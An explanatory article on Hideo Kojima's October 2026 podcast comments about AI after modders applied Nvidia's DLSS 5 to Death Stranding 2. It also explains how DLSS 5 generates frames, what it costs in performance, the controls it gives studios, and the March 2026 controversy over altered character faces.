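# Hideo Kojima's criticism of AI after DLSS 5 was applied to Death Stranding 2

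## What Kojima said about AI in October 2026

On 5 October 2026 the Japanese game director Hideo Kojima said on his podcast that he had "mixed feelings" about AI that alters finished works. His example was DLSS 5, a graphics feature from the chip maker Nvidia that uses an AI model to change how lighting and materials look while a game runs. Players had tried it on Kojima's game *Death Stranding 2: On the Beach*, and fans had sent him the results. By the next day games outlets in Britain, the United States and Poland had reported the remark, most of them as a criticism of AI.

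Kojima presents the talk show podcast KOJI10 with Maoko Hibi, a presenter at the Japanese broadcaster TBS, and Yohei Miyazaki (Wyciślak-Swoboda, 2026, *Najpierw przyjaciel, potem reklama dla Prady, teraz „mieszane uczucia”*, CD-Action). He discussed AI in episode 36, the first to premiere with official English subtitles (Parker, 2026, *Hideo Kojima Has ‘Mixed’ Feelings On DLSS 5*, Kotaku). The hosts covered many other topics, including cameos in the television drama *Vivant* and the film *Zootopia 2*, and Kojima's next games, *Physint* and *OD*. Kojima brought up DLSS 5 after a conversation about the first anniversary of *Death Stranding 2*.

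### The game and the technology

Kojima made his name with *Metal Gear*, a series of espionage games, and now runs his own studio, Kojima Productions. *Death Stranding 2* came out for the PlayStation 5 in June 2025. Its hero, Sam, is a porter, and the designers explained in PlayStation Blog's *Death Stranding 2* launch interview that they limited even the fighting to what a porter could physically do. Sam travels through Mexico and then Australia to reconnect scattered people. Liao (2025) discussed this premise with Kojima in *Hideo Kojima Speaks*. Many of the characters have the faces of recognisable real people, so a tool that changes faces in the game changes theirs. The actor Norman Reedus plays Sam, and the film director Nicolas Winding Refn lent his likeness to a character named Heartman.

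A game stores 3D models, surface textures and virtual lights, and the computer uses them to work out what the player should see at each moment. This is called rendering, and each complete picture is a frame. At 60 frames a second, the computer has about 17 milliseconds to render each one, and more detailed frames take longer.

Upscaling saves some of that time. The game renders a smaller picture, and software enlarges it and fills in the missing detail. PlayStation Blog's *007 First Light on PS5 Pro* (2026) describes Sony's version as a way to reconstruct "a sharper, more stable image from a lower internal resolution". A 4K picture (3,840 by 2,160 pixels) has four times as many pixels as one of 1,920 by 1,080, so an upscaler that goes from the smaller to the larger has to fill in a lot. But it is still meant to produce the picture the game would have drawn with more time.

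Deep Learning Super Sampling (DLSS) began as Nvidia's upscaler. Later versions added frame generation, in which AI inserts extra frames between the rendered ones. *Death Stranding 2* has had both since 19 March 2026, when Kojima Productions and Nixxes Software brought it to PC. Nvidia's *DLSS Comes To DEATH STRANDING 2* lists DLSS 4 with Multi Frame Generation, plus an upscaler that owners can update to version 4.5. Kojima's studio had therefore already shipped the game with some of Nvidia's AI, though of a different kind from what players added.

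Nvidia announced DLSS 5 the same month in *New DLSS 4 Games, Plus DLSS 5 Announced At GTC 2026* (2026), with release planned for the fall. It adds a generative model, an AI system that has learned from many examples to produce similar new material, in this case images. Nvidia says that the model "infuses pixels with photoreal lighting and materials", and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of "blending hand-crafted rendering with generative AI". The game still renders each frame, which guides the model, but the final image can differ from anything the game would have drawn at any resolution. Parker and other reporters sometimes call DLSS 5 "AI upscaling", which obscures this difference.

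Players and people in the industry strongly criticized the reveal because they thought the feature drastically changed the art direction of the games in the demonstration, according to VGC's *Resident Evil Requiem producer says DLSS 5 anger*. Kojima joined the argument half a year later.

### The passage, remark by remark

Kojima opened with a favorable description of DLSS 5, saying it can make computer-generated characters that were "close to the uncanny valley look like real people". The uncanny valley, which the roboticist Masahiro Mori described in 1970, is the unease many people feel at a figure that looks almost human. Kojima added that the technology had "caused a buzz". Parker found "buzz" generous, given how divided the reaction had been. Some early testers had seen the opposite effect on faces. Shanklin (2026), in *Early leak of NVIDIA's DLSS 5 has an uncanny valley problem*, reported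 "unspectacular results" from a pre-release version.

Kojima said people kept telling him that *Death Stranding 2* did not need DLSS 5 and that "it looks a little odd with it on". This is the harshest comment about the picture itself in the passage, and he was relaying other people's opinion. He does not say in any of the lines the press quoted that he found the images odd himself.

Parker's quotation has an omission mark at about this point, and Wyciślak-Swoboda's paraphrase probably supplies what is missing. By her account, Kojima said that the look of the game was not a question of technology, and that his team kept correcting the light in individual shots because it wanted the actors to look their best. In the film-like scenes of a game, developers set virtual lamps around a digital actor much as a film crew sets real ones, and a lamp's position determines which half of a face is in shadow.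 Kojima's team studied this with real lamps. A headline on GamesRadar+'s *Hideo Kojima* page mentions footage he shared of a "live-action lighting workshop" for the game. Lighting is one of the two things that DLSS 5 is designed to change.

He went on to a forecast. AI, he supposed, "will be built into everything, including cameras", and will improve pictures automatically.

He then said, "As a creator, I have mixed feelings about this technology." He began with the benefits, saying that AI is good at bringing old photographs to life and colouring them. He said people still restore old films in 4K by hand, that AI "could do that easily", and that "we might stop doing remakes one day". In games, a remake is a new production of an old work, with new models and often new design, while a remaster reissues the existing work at higher technical quality, and a restoration repairs damage or age.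 Since his example was film restoration, Kojima (or his translator) seems to have used "remakes" loosely, for any work that brings an old title up to a newer standard.

But Kojima said that, as the maker of the original, he "wouldn't want someone changing it too much". He explained that he had his reasons for lighting a scene in a certain way, and added, "It would be different if AI understood those intentions."

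When the conversation turned to the possibility of AI making changes on its own, Kojima said, "I wouldn't like that," according to GamesRadar+'s *Hideo Kojima addresses AI after DLSS 5 hit Death Stranding 2*. He said it might be different if he were controlling the AI in his own work, but added, "I don't know, though."

Kojima finished by predicting that "this will probably become standard". He said music remasters and film restorations still take engineers and production teams, who use AI to speed up parts of the job. GamingBolt's *Metal Gear Creator Doesn’t Like AI Tech Like DLSS 5* quotes the end of the passage in full. In it, Kojima said, "Maybe AI will eventually do all that automatically," and that the resolution might be even higher in a hundred years, but added, "I don't much like the idea."

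### What each objection was about

Kojima expressed dislike three times in this short passage, each time of something different.

| Kojima's words | What he was talking about | The exception he allowed |
|---|---|---|
| "I wouldn't want someone changing it too much" | Changes to a work by someone other than its maker | An AI that understood the maker's intentions |
| "I wouldn't like that" | AI that makes changes of its own accord | Perhaps, if he controlled the AI in his own work |
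| "I don't much like the idea" | AI that one day does all remastering and restoration automatically | None |

The best-known version of the remark is the GamesRadar+ headline, in which Kojima says "I don't much like the idea" of AI "taking work or control from artists". Kojima said the first phrase, but the outlet wrote the second, which combines two separate answers. "Work" has a fair basis in his last remark, because "all that" refers to jobs that people now do, and GamingBolt also took him to mean the replacement of engineers and production teams. But those people restore films and remaster music, and Kojima was not speaking there of artists in general or of jobs at game studios. "Control" comes from the earlier exchange about AI that acts by itself, in which he answered, "I wouldn't like that".

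Kotaku's headline applies the same closing sentence, "I Don't Much Like That Idea", to a third target, AI's failure to understand what creators intend. Kojima did worry about that, but he had said so several sentences earlier and in other words. GamingBolt goes furthest, writing in its headline that Kojima "Doesn't Like AI Tech Like DLSS 5". In the quoted lines, he says that he has mixed feelings, praises the use of AI on old photographs and films, and objects to particular uses of it, but he never says that he dislikes such technology.

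The reporters also disagree about which "original" Kojima had in mind when he spoke of his lighting. Parker applies the worry to 4K editions of films and new masters of classic albums, which might overwrite what the original artists wanted. GamingBolt applies it to scenes in *Death Stranding 2*. Kojima's sentence directly follows one about film restoration, which favours Parker's reading. But he did not make those films, and he had just described how his team lit its actors shot by shot, if Wyciślak-Swoboda has the order right, which favours GamingBolt's. Most likely, he was arguing from his own game to other people's works, knowing why he lit a scene as he did and assuming that a film director had reasons too.

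GamingBolt reads too much into another of Kojima's remarks when it reports that he is unsure whether technologies like DLSS 5 will play a major role at Kojima Productions. The claim appears to rest on the words "I don't know, though", which follow his remark about controlling AI in his own work. They express doubt about how he would feel in that case and don't mention the studio's plans. He sounded more settled in an interview the following month, calling AI "not a form of creation I find particularly interesting" (Đorđe P, 2026, *Hideo Kojima says AI lacks what makes the creative process fun*).

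Kojima spoke in Japanese, so all of these quotations are translations. The outlets print the same English sentences almost word for word, which suggests that they all used the official subtitles. (Kotaku's headline has "that idea" where the other two have "the idea".) A translator is unlikely to have invented the exceptions he allowed, for an AI that understood him or that he controlled, because they are whole clauses. The strength of his dislike is less certain. "I don't much like the idea" is mild in English, but that mildness depends on one translator's choice of "much" and may not match the Japanese. The order of his closing remarks is more certain, since GamesRadar+ and GamingBolt agree on it.

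### Who applied DLSS 5 to the game

Kojima Productions does not appear to have added DLSS 5 to *Death Stranding 2*. Parker noted on 5 October that no official support had been announced, and presumed that Kojima meant a leaked version. A day later, GamingBolt wrote that DLSS 5 was reaching more games over time, but did not name *Death Stranding 2* among them.

The pre-release file leaked in late August, shortly before DLSS 5 officially debuted in the basketball game *NBA 2K27* in September. Players added it to games whose makers had never planned for it, through unofficial changes known as mods. Parrish (2026), in *Modders Have Been Playing Around With DLSS 5*, judged that the feature "works" (her quotation marks) in games with realistic graphics and looks horrific in stylised ones. *Death Stranding 2* is realistic, so one would expect the least damage there, but its faces were already convincing,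 which leaves the model little to improve. Wyciślak-Swoboda writes that this is why the game became a main example in the debate, as a case where DLSS 5 may not be needed.

Kojima could have had an older comparison in mind. On 17 March 2026, two days before the PC release, the X account TheGameVerse posted a character from *Death Stranding 2* beside a DLSS 5 picture of Grace Ashcroft, the heroine of *Resident Evil Requiem*. Rasidi (2026) collected the replies in *Death Stranding 2 PC Launch Adds Fuel to DLSS 5 AI Slop*. Many people took the pair as proof that careful lighting made the new technology unnecessary, and one pointed out that Kojima's game achieved its look on a PlayStation 5. Defenders of DLSS 5 called the comparison unfair because the *Death Stranding 2* picture came from a cutscene and the other from live play.

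That post fits the first half of what people told Kojima, that his game did not need DLSS 5, but not the second half, that it looked odd "with it on". The pair of images from March showed his game with DLSS 5 off and a different game with it on. Kotaku also reports that the images people sent Kojima showed DLSS 5 in use on *Death Stranding 2*. Parker is therefore very probably right to presume that the pictures that prompted Kojima's remark came from players who had modified his game.

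## How DLSS 5 produces the picture a player sees

When DLSS 5 is on, a neural network on the player's graphics card generates a new version of each frame the game renders, and the player sees only the new version. Nvidia calls this method 3D-guided neural rendering.

### From the engine to the screen

In a close-up of a face with a lamp on the left, for example, the right cheek lies in shadow. The game engine, the software that runs the game, works out which point on the head each pixel shows, looks up the skin colour there and calculates how much of the lamp's light reaches it. The engine may do this at a reduced resolution, and the upscaler then enlarges the result. In the official version, DLSS 5 runs after the upscaler, as TechSpot explained when it tested *NBA 2K27* in September 2026, so the model works on a full-size picture.

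Nvidia's *DLSS 5*, the abstract of a technical paper by the company's researchers, lists four inputs to the model:

- the frame that the engine has just rendered
- motion vectors, which give the distance and direction that each part of the picture has moved since the last frame
- "carried temporal state", information that the model keeps from earlier frames
- "artistic-direction values", the studio's settings for how strongly the model may change fine detail or overall colour

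From these the model generates the new frame. Much of what it adds affects skin, hair and small shadows. Light enters skin, scatters under the surface and comes out nearby, which is why an ear glows red with a lamp behind it. Graphics programmers call this subsurface scattering, and games can usually render only a rough version of it. Nvidia also mentions light passing through hair and leaves, and deeper contact shadows, the thin dark areas where two surfaces almost touch. In the close-up, the model might warm the edge of the ear, darken the neck under the collar and soften the border of the shadow on the cheek.

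DLSS 5's network produces the added effects from the frame and from what it learned in training about how such scenes look. TechSpot, previewing the official release, stressed that these effects aren't physically simulated rays. DLSS 5 also leaves much of the frame unchanged. In Nvidia's own demonstration, low-quality textures stayed low-quality, simple shapes stayed simple, and a coarse reflection on the ground kept its structure. A better frame therefore gives a better result, and Nvidia recommends starting with ray tracing, in which the game engine follows simulated rays of light through the scene, because it gives the network a richer frame.

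If the player also uses frame generation, it adds extra frames last, and the display shows the rendered and generated frames in order.

The frame shows where the lamp's shadow fell, and the settings limit how much the model can change, but none of the four inputs records that a director wanted that cheek dark. Kojima said it would be different "if AI understood those intentions". DLSS 5 gives a studio some ways to limit the changes, but no way to specify why a scene looks as it does.

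### Keeping the picture steady

A convincing sequence of frames is harder to generate than a convincing still. If a character's ear came out slightly redder in one frame and paler in the next, the player would see it flicker. Motion vectors help prevent this. When the head turns, they might show that the ear has moved twelve pixels to the right, so the model can match it with the ear in the previous frame.

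This works less well for light than for objects. Frame generation in DLSS 4 also depends on motion vectors, and Nvidia's researchers wrote that these are accurate for many pixels but inaccurate for reflections and specular highlights, the bright spots on shiny surfaces. A test that used only the engine's vectors also made shadows stutter. For example, when a wet face turns, the highlight slides across the skin, but the vector follows the skin itself. DLSS 5 changes highlights, reflections and shadows, so it has to learn when to rely on the vectors instead of always using them to carry its last result forward.

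The abstract describes the process as "causal", meaning the model uses only the present and the past. Programs that generate video can process a batch of frames together and adjust the early ones to suit the later ones. A game can't, because the player hasn't decided what happens next, and waiting for later frames would delay the response to the controls. The model takes in one frame and outputs one frame at a time, and in that sense Peddie is right to write, in *DLSS 5 moves AI into rendering*, that it processes each frame independently. But the state it carries forward links each frame to those before it.

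### Why the model takes a single step

DLSS 5 is a diffusion model, a type of model trained to recover clean images from images with noise added. To generate a picture, an ordinary diffusion model starts from noise and removes a little at a time, often over dozens of steps, running the whole network at each step.

That is far too slow for a game. In February 2026, a month before Nvidia announced DLSS 5, the graphics paper *Neural Image Space Tessellation effect* rejected generative models as a way to make crude 3D shapes look smooth, on the grounds that their repeated steps were too hard to fit into real-time rendering.

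AlayaRenderer is a research system that generates video from a game engine's data. *Generative World Renderer at the Speed of Play* (2026) reports that a 50-step version ran at 1.53 frames a second. That is about 650 milliseconds a frame, or 13 milliseconds a step if the steps took all of that time. At 60 frames a second, only 17 milliseconds are available for each frame, so even a single step would have left little time for the game's own rendering. The researchers then trained a new version to get nearly the same result in four steps, a technique known as distillation, and replaced other parts with lighter ones. According to *Matrix-Game 4.0* (2026), the new version runs at 31.5 frames a second on one H200, an Nvidia chip for data centres, but only at 832 by 448 pixels, while a 4K frame has 22 times as many pixels.

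DLSS 5 generates its frame in one step. It can do this partly because the rendered frame already shows where everything is and roughly how it looks. The model only has to change that frame, which is much easier than starting from nothing. DLSS 5 also works in "pixel space", directly on the picture. Many image generators, including AlayaRenderer, first compress the picture into a smaller code, work on the code and then expand it again. Compression reduces the computation in each step, but the conversions take time and can lose fine detail. DLSS 5 has only one step, so it would gain less from compression, which probably explains why Nvidia chose pixel space.

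The model is also small. Since October 2026 it has had about 118 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while large image generators have billions.

### What "deterministic" promises

Nvidia describes DLSS 5 as deterministic, meaning that identical input frames give consistent output, so a character's face can't change from one moment to the next by chance alone. By contrast, image generators normally produce a different picture each time they are given the same prompt, because each picture starts from different random noise.

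This is useful to a studio because its artists can check a scene, approve the result and expect players with the same version and settings to see the same thing. But the word means less than it may seem to.

Successive frames in play are almost never identical, because the camera, the character or the scenery moves. It matters to the player that slightly different frames produce only slightly different results, and a deterministic model can fail at that. Nvidia's researchers treat this as a separate property, temporal stability, and write that they trained the model for it. Only tests in motion can show how stable the results are.

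The carried state is one of the model's inputs, so two players who reach exactly the same view by different routes could see small differences, even though the model is deterministic. The result also depends on the version of the model. Nvidia offers studios several versions, and it replaced the one in *NBA 2K27* six weeks after launch.

A deterministic change can still be wrong. If DLSS 5 brightens a cheek that a director wanted dark, it will brighten it the same way each time.

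### How training ties the output to the scene

Nvidia's researchers name two obstacles to using a general image generator in a game. Such models are too slow, and they "do not reliably preserve developer-authored scene content and structure", even when the picture looks plausible. For example, a general model asked to make a character's face more realistic may well turn it into a different person's face.

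Their remedy is to use the renderer's own data in training. While an engine draws a frame, it can also store hidden pictures of the same view, called a G-buffer, which record facts about the scene at every pixel. One records albedo, the colour of a surface before any light falls on it, and another records surface normals, the directions surfaces face. It may be hard to tell from the visible frame alone whether a dark patch on a cheek is a shadow, a bruise or a smear of mud. The albedo picture distinguishes a shadow from mud because only the mud appears in it.

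The abstract's term for this use of the data is "consistency supervision". Supervision generally means comparing the model's output with known facts during training and adjusting the model when the two disagree. If the output turned the mud into clean skin or moved the jawline, that would count as an error. After enough corrections, the model can distinguish surface from light in an ordinary frame.

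Sources disagree about whether the model also receives the hidden pictures while the game runs. Peddie writes that its inputs can include albedo, normals, depth and surface roughness. Nvidia's researchers list only the four inputs above and mention scene attributes only when discussing training. The company's launch article supports their account. It gives the input as a frame's colour and motion vectors, and describes a network that interprets engine data "directly from the rendered frame".

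The researchers' account is more reliable because they built the system and their abstract explicitly distinguishes training from use. If Peddie is wrong, the mistake is understandable, since AlayaRenderer and several other research systems do take a G-buffer at run time, and the same launch article loosely says that the rendered frame comes "complete with" its geometry, textures and lighting buffers. The model also appears to be able to work without these buffers. TechSpot's *DLSS 5 Just Got a Lot Faster, but Is It Worth Using?* links to the site's news story about an app that applies DLSS 5 to the entire Windows desktop, which has no surface normals.

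A model that needed a G-buffer would have been much harder to add to *Death Stranding 2* without its makers' help. A model that works from the visible picture has to estimate information the engine already stores, and it can get this wrong, for instance by mistaking blue lamplight on a wall for blue paint.

Training of this kind also protects some parts of a picture better than others. The shape of a face and the colour of its skin should stay the same, so any change to them is an error. Lighting setups, such as the one Kojima gave as an example of a deliberate choice, are harder to protect because Nvidia built the model to change lighting. The launch article includes "detailed lighting" in the data the model learns to recognise, so the game's lighting still guides the result. But the training can't hold the model to the original lighting as strictly as to the original face shape, or DLSS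 5 would have little left to do.

### The difference from earlier DLSS

Earlier versions of DLSS were designed to match a reference image. The clearest example is Ray Reconstruction, a part of DLSS that cleans up ray-traced lighting. A game has time to trace only a few rays of light for each pixel, which leaves the picture speckled. Nvidia's researchers rendered clean images using tens of thousands of samples per pixel, then judged their network by how closely its output matched them. Upscaling follows the same principle, with a high-resolution rendering as the reference.

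According to Nvidia's researchers, DLSS 5 is the first DLSS technology "to generate the final displayed appearance" instead of reconstructing what the renderer would have produced at higher cost. With the older features, they say, realism "remains bounded by what the renderer can represent and simulate". DLSS 5 goes beyond that limit by drawing on images of the real world. Even if a studio let its computers render the close-up of the face for a week, the result would not match the DLSS 5 version, because the extra glow in the ear does not come from the renderer.

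Kojima's objection therefore applies much more to DLSS 5 than to the features his game officially supports, though not because those features use less AI. DLSS 4 can generate three extra frames for each rendered one. With the upscaler in Performance mode, which doubles the image's width and height, the engine draws a quarter of the pixels in a quarter of the frames, and AI generates the other 15 out of every 16 pixels. (Nvidia's figure for DLSS 4.5, with five extra frames, is 23 out of 24.) A player who uses DLSS 4 this way in *Death Stranding 2* already sees a picture generated mostly by neural networks.

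But those networks are designed to reproduce the scene as Kojima's team lit it. When they fail, they produce faults that Nvidia would want to fix, such as a ghostly trail behind a moving object or skin that looks painted. Lightening the shadowed cheek would be a bug in DLSS 4, but in DLSS 5 it may be what Nvidia intended.

Nvidia responds that the limits of real-time rendering forced developers to strip out detail they wanted, and that DLSS 5 lets them "realize their original artistic vision". That may be true of some games. An artist who wanted light to glow through an ear but couldn't render it in real time might be grateful. But the picture that artist had in mind never existed, so nobody can compare the output with it, and the claim depends on the artist looking at the result and agreeing. The claim is also weaker for a game whose makers corrected the light shot by shot, as Kojima says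 his team did, because they adjusted the lights until the frames their renderer could produce looked right.

### What it costs in frame rate

The delay from an added step is clearer in milliseconds per frame than in frames per second, because the same delay lowers a fast game's frame rate more than a slow one's. Milliseconds per frame are 1,000 divided by the frame rate.

The first widely reported performance figure came from the leaked build. A developer of RenoDX, a set of tools for modifying games, got it running in the action game *Control* at 4K on an RTX 5070 Ti, an upper mid-range card. Tom's Hardware's *Modders get leaked DLSS 5 running in Control* reported a drop from 71 to 35 frames a second. The time per frame rose from about 14 milliseconds to about 29, so DLSS 5 took about as long as everything else in the frame. The figure is only a rough guide, since the developer didn't give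 the settings or the internal resolution and had the effect working only on characters.

For *NBA 2K27*, Nvidia advertised up to 370 frames a second at 4K with DLSS 5 on an RTX 5090, its fastest gaming card. That total includes frame generation in its sixfold mode, which adds up to five generated frames for each rendered one, as Nvidia (2026) explains in its introduction to DLSS 4.5. Peddie and TechSpot both divided the total by six to get about 62 rendered frames a second. TechSpot also noted that, according to Nvidia's slide, the card rendered the game at 227 frames a second in full 4K without any DLSS. With DLSS 5, the displayed rate therefore rose by more than half, while the rendered rate fell by almost three quarters, even with upscaling. Generated frames make motion look smoother, but they don't make the game respond to the controls any faster.

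Nvidia had not published a test that changed only DLSS 5, so reviewers ran their own. On the RTX 5090 at 4K, TechSpot measured 192 frames a second with the feature off and 76 with it on, a loss of 60 per cent. Digital Foundry, a British outlet specialising in technical analysis of games, measured 128.4 and 62.7, a loss of 51 per cent, according to Notebookcheck. The percentages differ because the tests started from different frame rates, but the time added to each frame was similar. TechSpot puts it at 7.9 milliseconds and Digital Foundry at 8.3.

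Engadget's *NVIDIA's DLSS 5 adds subtle details to NBA 2K27* reports a smaller drop on the same card, from 240 to 150 frames per second, which would mean DLSS 5 adds only 2.5 milliseconds per frame. But the reviewer mentions turning up Nvidia's other graphics technology, so these frame rates probably include generated frames. If they do, they don't show the rendering time.

TechSpot repeated its test on every card in the RTX 50 series and worked out how long DLSS 5 took on each. The table gives its results for the September model and its estimate of the frame rate with DLSS 5 in a game that ran at 120 frames a second without it.

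| Card | Added time at 4K | 120 fps at 4K becomes | Added time at 1440p | 120 fps at 1440p becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 7.9 ms | 62 | 3.6 ms | 84 |
| RTX 5080 | 13.7 ms | 45 | 6.1 ms | 69 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 17.0 ms | 40 | 7.8 ms | 62 |
| RTX 5070 | 22.1 ms | 33 | 10.2 ms | 54 |
| RTX 5060 | 37.8 ms | 22 | 16.9 ms | 40 |

In the first entry, a frame takes 8.3 milliseconds at 120 frames a second, and DLSS 5 adds 7.9, for a total of 16.2, or about 62 frames a second. The RTX 5070 Ti needed 17.0 milliseconds for DLSS 5 alone, so no game could reach 60 frames a second on it at 4K with DLSS 5 on. Those 17.0 milliseconds are somewhat more than the 14 or 15 that the *Control* figures imply. The modder's settings are unknown and may explain the difference, since some mods run DLSS 5 before the upscaler, on a smaller picture.

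In the official version, the time DLSS 5 takes per frame depends almost entirely on the graphics card and the number of pixels in the final picture. A 4K frame has 2.25 times as many pixels as a 1440p frame and took 2.2 times as long on average. Lowering the game's settings or using the upscaler, the usual ways to speed up a slow game, helps little because both reduce the engine's work but not DLSS 5's. On the RTX 5090, going from the highest settings to the lowest added 9 frames per second. On an RTX 5060 Ti at 1440p, the upscaler raised the frame rate from 46 to 50 frames per second. TechSpot concluded that the launch version was close to a technical demonstration, which most people might turn on for screenshots and then turn off to play.

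Kojima probably saw DLSS 5 in still images or short clips. People can make these even if the game runs too poorly to play, so they could spread far more widely than regular use of DLSS 5. A still image also hides any flicker.

### The faster model of October 2026

Nvidia announced a new model on 13 October, eight days after Kojima's podcast, and it reached *NBA 2K27* on the 16th, according to Nvidia's *DLSS 5 Comes To Hogwarts Legacy & RTX Spark* (2026). The company removed about a quarter of the parameters, leaving 118 million. According to Nvidia figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia doubles DLSS 5 performance, reduces 4K VRAM usage by 20%*, the new model takes half as long and uses 20 per cent less video memory at 4K, with similar picture quality. Nvidia puts the total gain since March, when the demonstration needed two RTX 5090s, at tenfold.

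Making the model twice as fast doesn't double the frame rate, because the engine still takes just as long. In TechSpot's September figures for the RTX 5090 at 4K, the engine took 5.2 milliseconds per frame and DLSS 5 took 7.9. Halving DLSS 5's time would bring the total to about 9.2 milliseconds, or 109 frames a second instead of 76. That is 1.4 times the frame rate, the most that Nvidia promises. On the RTX 5070 Ti at 4K, the same change would cut DLSS 5's time to 8.5 milliseconds. The card could then reach 60 frames a second, but only in a game that ran at about 120 without DLSS 5.

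TechSpot tested the new model on 21 October and found it nearly twice as fast, though it still reduced performance heavily. Modders soon moved the new model into unsupported games and reported gains of up to 90 per cent in *The Witcher 3*, according to Tom's Hardware's *Official DLSS 5 running on unsupported games*. The pictures that fans sent Kojima must have come from an older model, but TechSpot found that image quality had changed little, so the update gives no reason to think he would like newer pictures better.

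### Which machines can run it

Nvidia officially supports DLSS 5 on desktop and laptop cards in the RTX 50 series, which it launched in 2025, and on PCs with its RTX Spark chip. Subscribers to the top tier of GeForce NOW, Nvidia's streaming service, can use it on almost any device because the game runs in a data centre. HardverFokusz.hu's *Nvidia DLSS 5* (2026) gave this list on 5 November, the day *Hogwarts Legacy* received the feature. Nvidia showcased that game at 300 frames a second at 4K on an RTX 5090. This figure included sixfold frame generation, so the card was rendering about 50 frames a second.

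Modders have run DLSS 5 on every generation of RTX card back to the 20 series of 2018. Nvidia told TechSpot that it plans to support the RTX 40 series once performance improves on the newer cards. The model uses FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits, and only the 40 and 50 series have circuits for it. On the 20 and 30 series, modders had to switch to 16-bit numbers to get more than a few frames a second.

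*Death Stranding 2* first appeared on the PlayStation 5, which can't run DLSS because its graphics chip comes from Nvidia's competitor AMD. Players can therefore apply DLSS 5 only to the PC version.

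## What studios can control in DLSS 5, and whether that preserves an artist's intention

Nvidia's main response to the charge that DLSS 5 overrides artists is that it gives them controls. A studio that officially adds the feature can choose among several models, set the strength of two kinds of change, and limit the effect to parts of the picture. In its September 2026 launch article, Nvidia says the engine frame "defines what must remain" and the artist "directs what may change".

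### The controls and what they change

A studio first picks from several models that Nvidia supplies. The models have different parameters, so they produce different pictures from the same frame. The studio can use one model throughout the game or switch between scenes. Nvidia suggests using one model for dense outdoor foliage and another for dramatic interiors, or one for gameplay and another for cutscenes.

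Two sliders then set how much the chosen model may change the image. Tone intensity controls changes to low-frequency detail, the broad light and colour that remain when a picture of a face is blurred until its features vanish. This might include an orange cast, or one side being brighter than the other. The blur removes high-frequency detail such as eyelashes, pores and the thin shadow under the lower lip, which structure intensity controls. Nvidia also puts reflections and subsurface scattering under structure, along with ambient occlusion, the darkening of creases and corners that little of the surrounding light reaches.

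Nvidia says that with tone intensity at zero, a game shows "the exact colors from the rendered frame". If structure intensity is above zero, this can be true only of the broad colours, because a new contact shadow still darkens the pixels it falls on.

Masks limit where the changes apply. DLSS 5 can make a mask automatically by recognising the objects in a frame, which lets a studio strengthen the effect on scenery and reduce it on characters, or the reverse. A studio can also supply a mask from the game engine, such as one covering only glassware, water droplets or foliage. Because the engine draws every object, it has an exact record of which pixels belong to each. The automatic mask takes less work, but it could plausibly go wrong on unusual cases, such as a face on a poster.

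These controls mostly govern how much the model changes the image and where. An artist who wants a colder shadow on a wall has to change the lamp in the game and then check the model's output, though Nvidia mentions "custom neural lighting tweaks" for masked objects, which may allow more specific control.

Players get none of these settings. The publisher 2K's help page for *NBA 2K27* lists a single switch for them in the video settings, labelled "DLSS Neural Rendering". Creative Bloq's *Even major developers were shocked by Nvidia's DLSS 5 announcement* (2026) reported that people told Nvidia in March they wanted "the upscaling but not the AI faces". They can have that, because the switch is separate from the upscaler. But they can't keep the new lighting on the scenery and turn it off on the faces unless the studio has set the game up that way.

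### The controls in use

Peter Kavic, a senior producer at Visual Concepts, which develops *NBA 2K27*, said his team set the overall tone and style to match the game's existing art direction. It then adjusted the detail on characters with a "per pixel uplift control mask" to respect the athletes' likenesses. Such a mask holds a separate strength for every pixel, so a studio could, for example, apply the full effect to a player's hair and half of it to his cheeks.

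Engadget called the result "very subtle", with more texture on faces and arms and slightly more realistic shadows. It said the players looked "almost like plastic mannequins" with DLSS 5 off, but that DLSS 5 brought no major benefit in the wide shots people see for most of a match. DSOGaming was more enthusiastic. It considered lighting one of the biggest problems of recent *NBA 2K* games, with plastic-looking players and a flat crowd, and found that DLSS 5 fixed both.

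GamesBeat's *Nvidia’s DLSS 5 looks compelling in NBA 2K* (2026), based on a demonstration before launch, is also favorable, but it notes that the effect could add wrinkles and make players look older. Its reporter thought the players also looked more real. In a basketball game, anyone can check this against a photograph of the athlete. If he has those wrinkles, the model has improved his likeness, and if he doesn't, the studio can lower the setting.

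That makes *NBA 2K27* an easy test. Kavic says the game aims to look like a real television broadcast, so realism is its art direction. The arena is lit to make the match visible, not to tell a story. Tom's Guide's *I tested DLSS 5 in NBA 2K27 on a mid-range gaming laptop* agrees with Parrish that DLSS 5 suits photorealistic games better than stylised ones. But a photorealistic game can also use unrealistic lighting for a reason, and Kojima says his game does.

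*Hogwarts Legacy*, a Harry Potter role-playing game, is closer to that case. Its developers can set the effect separately for the environment and the characters, according to *Hogwarts Legacy holt sich DLSS 5, nur nicht jede Grafikkarte darf mit* (SecurityDog, 2026). Nvidia said the aim was to improve the surroundings "while preserving character identity".

Hogwarts Legacy had also featured in the March demonstrations. Tom's Hardware's *We got a first look at Nvidia's DLSS 5* described students in front of sunlit windows who gained a bright rim around their hair and clothes, and darker folds in their robes. The version released on 5 November changed much less. Creative Bloq's *Nvidia DLSS 5 in Hogwarts Legacy looks surprisingly subtle* found little of the feared damage to the art direction, judging by Nvidia's launch trailer. Some viewers could hardly see a difference. One joked that the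 comparison showed "Before vs Before", and another complained that players lost frame rate for almost nothing.

The trailer is weak evidence about a long game because Nvidia chose the scenes, but the complaint describes a real trade-off. DLSS 5 takes about as long per frame however little it changes the image. If a studio limits those changes to protect its art, players lose about as much frame rate for a smaller visual change. A studio that wants to keep all its lighting decisions has little reason to add DLSS 5.

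*War Thunder*, a military vehicle game, was due to follow in mid-November, and the martial arts game *Where Winds Meet* on 23 November. GamesRadar+'s *Official DLSS 5 support arrives in more games* predicted that these releases would show how differently developers could steer the technology, whereas unofficial versions apply it "as a blanket over the artwork". *Resident Evil Requiem* and *Starfield*, the games at the centre of the argument in March, were not on the November list.

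### The dispute of March 2026

Nvidia's first video switched DLSS 5 on and off over the face of Grace Ashcroft, the heroine of *Resident Evil Requiem*. PC Gamer's *DLSS 5 clearly overwrites game characters with AI beauty standards* describes fuller lips and sharper cheekbones. Its writer replayed the transition several times to check that he hadn't mistaken new lighting for a new face, and saw "a substantially altered face" every time. Other critics pointed to her hair. According to OpenCritic's *Capcom And Ubisoft Developers Were Reportedly Unaware Of Nvidia's Controversial DLSS 5*, DLSS 5 turned the light filtering through it into blonde highlights, which would mean the model treated light as surface colour.

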